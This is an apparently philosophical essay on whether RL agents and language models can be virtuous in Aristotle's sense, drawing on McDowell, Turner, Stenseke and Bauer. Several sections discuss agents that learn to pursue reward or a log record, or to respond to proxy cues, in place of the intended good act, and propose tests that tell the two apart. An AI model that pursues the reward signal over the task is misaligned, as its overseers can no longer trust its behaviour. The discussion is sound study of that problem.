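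Aristotle thought that some acts, such as theft and murder, are always wrong, in any amount. But he noted that their names already imply that they are bad, which makes them hard to encode as fixed bans. To enforce a ban on murder, an agent must first distinguish murder from killing in self-defence, which takes judgement. A ban on a physical act, such as pointing a weapon at a person, is easier to enforce but will sometimes forbid the right action.

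### Practice and correction

A different reply is that virtue has no formula but resembles a skill. The philosopher Julia Annas argues that people acquire virtue much as pianists learn to play, through what Stenseke summarises as active, intelligent practice, rather than by memorising a complete set of rules. Aristotle similarly wrote that people become just by doing just acts, as they become lyre-players by playing the lyre. Reinforcement learning resembles this kind of practice more closely than programming a list of duties does.

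Don Howard and Ioan Muntean took up the comparison when they proposed evolving populations of neural networks and keeping those that handle moral problems best. Stenseke objects that the search would take an infeasible amount of computation, and that even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a morally excellent agent, partly because Howard and Muntean don't clearly define success.

This points to a general weakness in the reply. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. Practice improves whatever the teacher corrects, and in reinforcement learning the correction comes from the reward. If a fixed formula supplies the reward, training also reinforces the formula's mistakes.

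McDowell describes a different kind of correction that people also get, in which a pupil is shown what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and can then handle new ones. The examples alone do not determine what to do in a new case. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to add 2 continues correctly up to 1000 but then writes 1004 and 1008. Nothing the pupil wrote before 1000 showed that this would happen. In McDowell's view, most pupils go on as expected because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers, including a sense of which things are alike.

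The language model trained on the total payoff behaved like Wittgenstein's pupil when it kept cooperating in a game where cooperation lowered the total. A table with eight entries has none of the background McDowell describes, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have picked up some of it. That could help explain why Anthropic's model improved more from examples that included reasons than from examples without them, though the improvement does not show that the model acted for those reasons.

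Even if practice worked perfectly, comparing virtues to skills would explain only how an agent learns to do the right thing. Aristotle separated the two because virtue requires choosing the act for its own sake, which skill does not.

### Acting for the reward

McDowell holds that an act does not show kindness if the agent needed "some extraneous incentive" to do it, such as a good reputation. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people are not honest if they deal fairly only because it benefits them. A critic can argue that reinforcement learners do everything for reward, so nothing they do can be kind.

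The objection that a trait instilled by reward cannot be a virtue confuses how an agent acquired the trait with why it acts now. Parents praise and scold their children. Aristotle wanted children brought up to take pleasure in the right things and feel pain at the wrong ones, and he described punishment as a kind of cure. If an upbringing by reward ruled out virtue, few people could be virtuous. The objection would have to be instead that the trained agent still acts for the sake of reward.

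*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent with reward usually does not make it seek reward. Reward changes an agent so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, for example, the pleasure reinforces the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby and that seeing friends will be fun. It reinforces thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Similarly, a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts away rubbish may learn to recognise and pick up rubbish without coming to care about the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

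How well this reply applies depends on the training method. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and says that an agent already motivated by reward could become more so. That matters for language models, which are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says the essay does not analyse that case. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The reply is weakest for the Q-learners in the two-player games. Each one's table contains only eight estimates of future reward, so if such an agent can have a reason for acting, that reason must be reward.

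Even where Turner is right that the agent does not act for reward, it may not act out of kindness either. Turner points out that training favours anything that regularly accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, an agent trained to reach the goal may learn to go to red objects. Similarly, the language models that behaved differently when researchers swapped the words for cooperating and defecting had partly learned to respond to the words themselves.

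To test whether an agent acts out of kindness, an assessor can separate the kind result from the signal that normally accompanies it. Turning off the reward is less informative, because an agent whose weights are fixed after training behaves the same without it. The assessor could, for example, make the delivery robot choose between letting another robot pass when its log will not record this and triggering a log entry when nobody is waiting. If it triggers the log entry, it has learned to pursue the record. If it lets the other robot pass, it has met one necessary condition for acting out of kindness, though it could still be responding to some feature that the assessor has not varied.

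### Learning from exemplars

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that we first want to be like some people and unlike others, and then form our ideas of virtue and vice by comparing them, rather than starting with criteria for goodness. Designers who distrust formulas for virtue can follow this approach by choosing exemplars and training an agent to learn from what they do.

Someone still has to choose the exemplars. Stenseke describes a 2019 formal model in which an agent admires another whose actions repeatedly give it a pleasant emotion. That emotion depends on whether the action brought about something the agent desired, so an agent with bad desires could admire bad exemplars. Stenseke also mentions the worry that the engineers who choose the exemplars would have to be virtuous themselves.

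The philosopher William Bauer objects that agents that learn by imitating people will be only as virtuous as those people and may miss widely accepted rules. Stenseke doubts this, because a student can surpass a teacher through better judgement or stronger will, and can learn from bad people how not to behave. Human students can do this because they have some standard besides resemblance to the teacher. An agent trained purely to imitate lacks such a standard, so Bauer's objection still applies to it.

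Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that an agent start with demonstrations and simple teachers that give only rough guidance, such as avoiding clearly harmful actions, and then use interaction to refine what it has learned. This is more realistic than relying on perfect exemplars, but the refinement needs feedback, so the designer again has to decide what to reward. An agent can also copy what an exemplar did more easily than it can learn what the exemplar noticed, and McDowell considers the noticing essential.

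### Three proposals for artificial virtue

Ghasemi and Crowley treat a virtue as a disposition of the whole policy, to be tested with their retention score. This is a reasonable way to study Aristotle's third condition, firm character, but it provides much less evidence about the second, because a trait can persist for many reasons. Ghasemi and Crowley also want to draw on other traditions, including Confucian ideas about the obligations of particular roles and the Daoist ideal of non-coercive action, which they translate into rewards for low-impact, reversible steps.

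Aristotle's highest good is *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing. Stenseke proposes turning it into a reward for progress towards a goal the designer sets, such as receiving more praise and less blame. The agent's virtues are whatever dispositions help it succeed at that goal. Virtue can then be defined without already knowing who is virtuous, and exemplars can be identified by their greater success at the same goal.

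For Aristotle, however, acting virtuously is part of flourishing and not just a means to it. He considered honour too superficial to be the highest good because it depends on the people who give it, and he noted that people seek it to assure themselves of their own goodness. An agent that acts for praise also has the motive that McDowell says disqualifies an act from being kind. Stenseke could choose a better goal, but if that goal leaves out virtue, the agent's good conduct is still only a means to it. If the goal includes virtue, the designer needs to know what virtue is before writing the reward.

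Vishwanath and colleagues openly lower the requirements for virtue. Their artificial virtues need no emotions, consciousness or moral agency, and designers define them for each application. A search-and-rescue robot, for example, could have "artificial bravery" if it balances risk and caution well. They accept that an agent playing an immigration officer does not understand what a family or a bribe is; such an agent therefore fails even Aristotle's first condition.

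They still want the agent to act for the right reasons, and they worry that reward-based training will look consequentialist. They propose combining affinity-based learning with methods that explain the agent's decisions. The loss term does not solve the problem, since it is another quantity that training minimizes, and an agent can match a pattern without grasping why the pattern is good. The explanations are more promising. If they are accurate, an assessor can see whether a rescue robot turned back because of the danger or an irrelevant detail.

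### Bauer's utilitarian alternative

Bauer thinks designers should instead build a two-level utilitarian agent, which combines established moral rules with a utility calculator that works out which action would do the most good. The rules guide ordinary decisions, and the calculator can help when the rules conflict. Bauer argues that this design captures the most important features of Howard and Muntean's virtuous agent and has further advantages. It could use neural networks to discover new rules, and it starts from established rules that an agent that only imitates exemplars might never learn.

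If behaviour is all that matters, Bauer's argument is serious, because he does not have to show that the agent has any particular motive. A hospital could also read the rules before using the agent, which it could not do with a character spread over a network's weights. But the agent needs judgement at both levels, to recognise which rule applies and when a case is unusual enough to need calculation, and McDowell expects any code to fail at this. To calculate, the agent also needs everyone's payoffs, which are hard to measure in a hospital. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) finds crucial problems with both the virtuous and the utilitarian design, and traces them to the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

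### Being virtuous and acting as the virtuous would

Much of this dispute concerns two standards, one for acts and one for the people who do them. Aristotle distinguished the two when he wrote that an act is just if a just person would do it, but that the person who does it is just only if he does it as just people do. On Hursthouse's definition, which uses only the standard for acts, an action is right if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances, whatever the motive of the person who does it.

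Many applications only require an agent to do the right thing reliably. People who meet a delivery robot in a corridor want it to give way at the right moments, and its motives make no difference to them. The same is true of a program that divides bandwidth, sets traffic lights or checks tax returns. If such an agent behaves dependably, the objection that it acts for the wrong reason has no practical force. Even the objection that virtue cannot be reduced to rules may matter little when the range of situations is small, since the designer can test most of them and have a person handle the rest.

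A general assistant is a harder case, because it will meet situations that nobody tested. Even if its developers care only about behaviour, how well it behaves in a new situation depends on which features of the situation it responds to. An assistant that is honest because it recognises deception is more likely to stay honest in an unfamiliar task than one that has learned to avoid certain phrases. Developers therefore need the assistant to have part of what Aristotle and McDowell describe, a sensitivity to the features that make an act kind or honest. They can leave open whether it values kindness for its own sake.

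Motive matters in companionship. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of a man who visits a friend in hospital and tells her that he came out of duty, or to maximise the general happiness. He has done the right thing, but the visit means less to her. A company that sells a robot as a kind companion invites customers to believe that the robot keeps them company out of kindness, and a high score on a kindness reward would not justify that belief.
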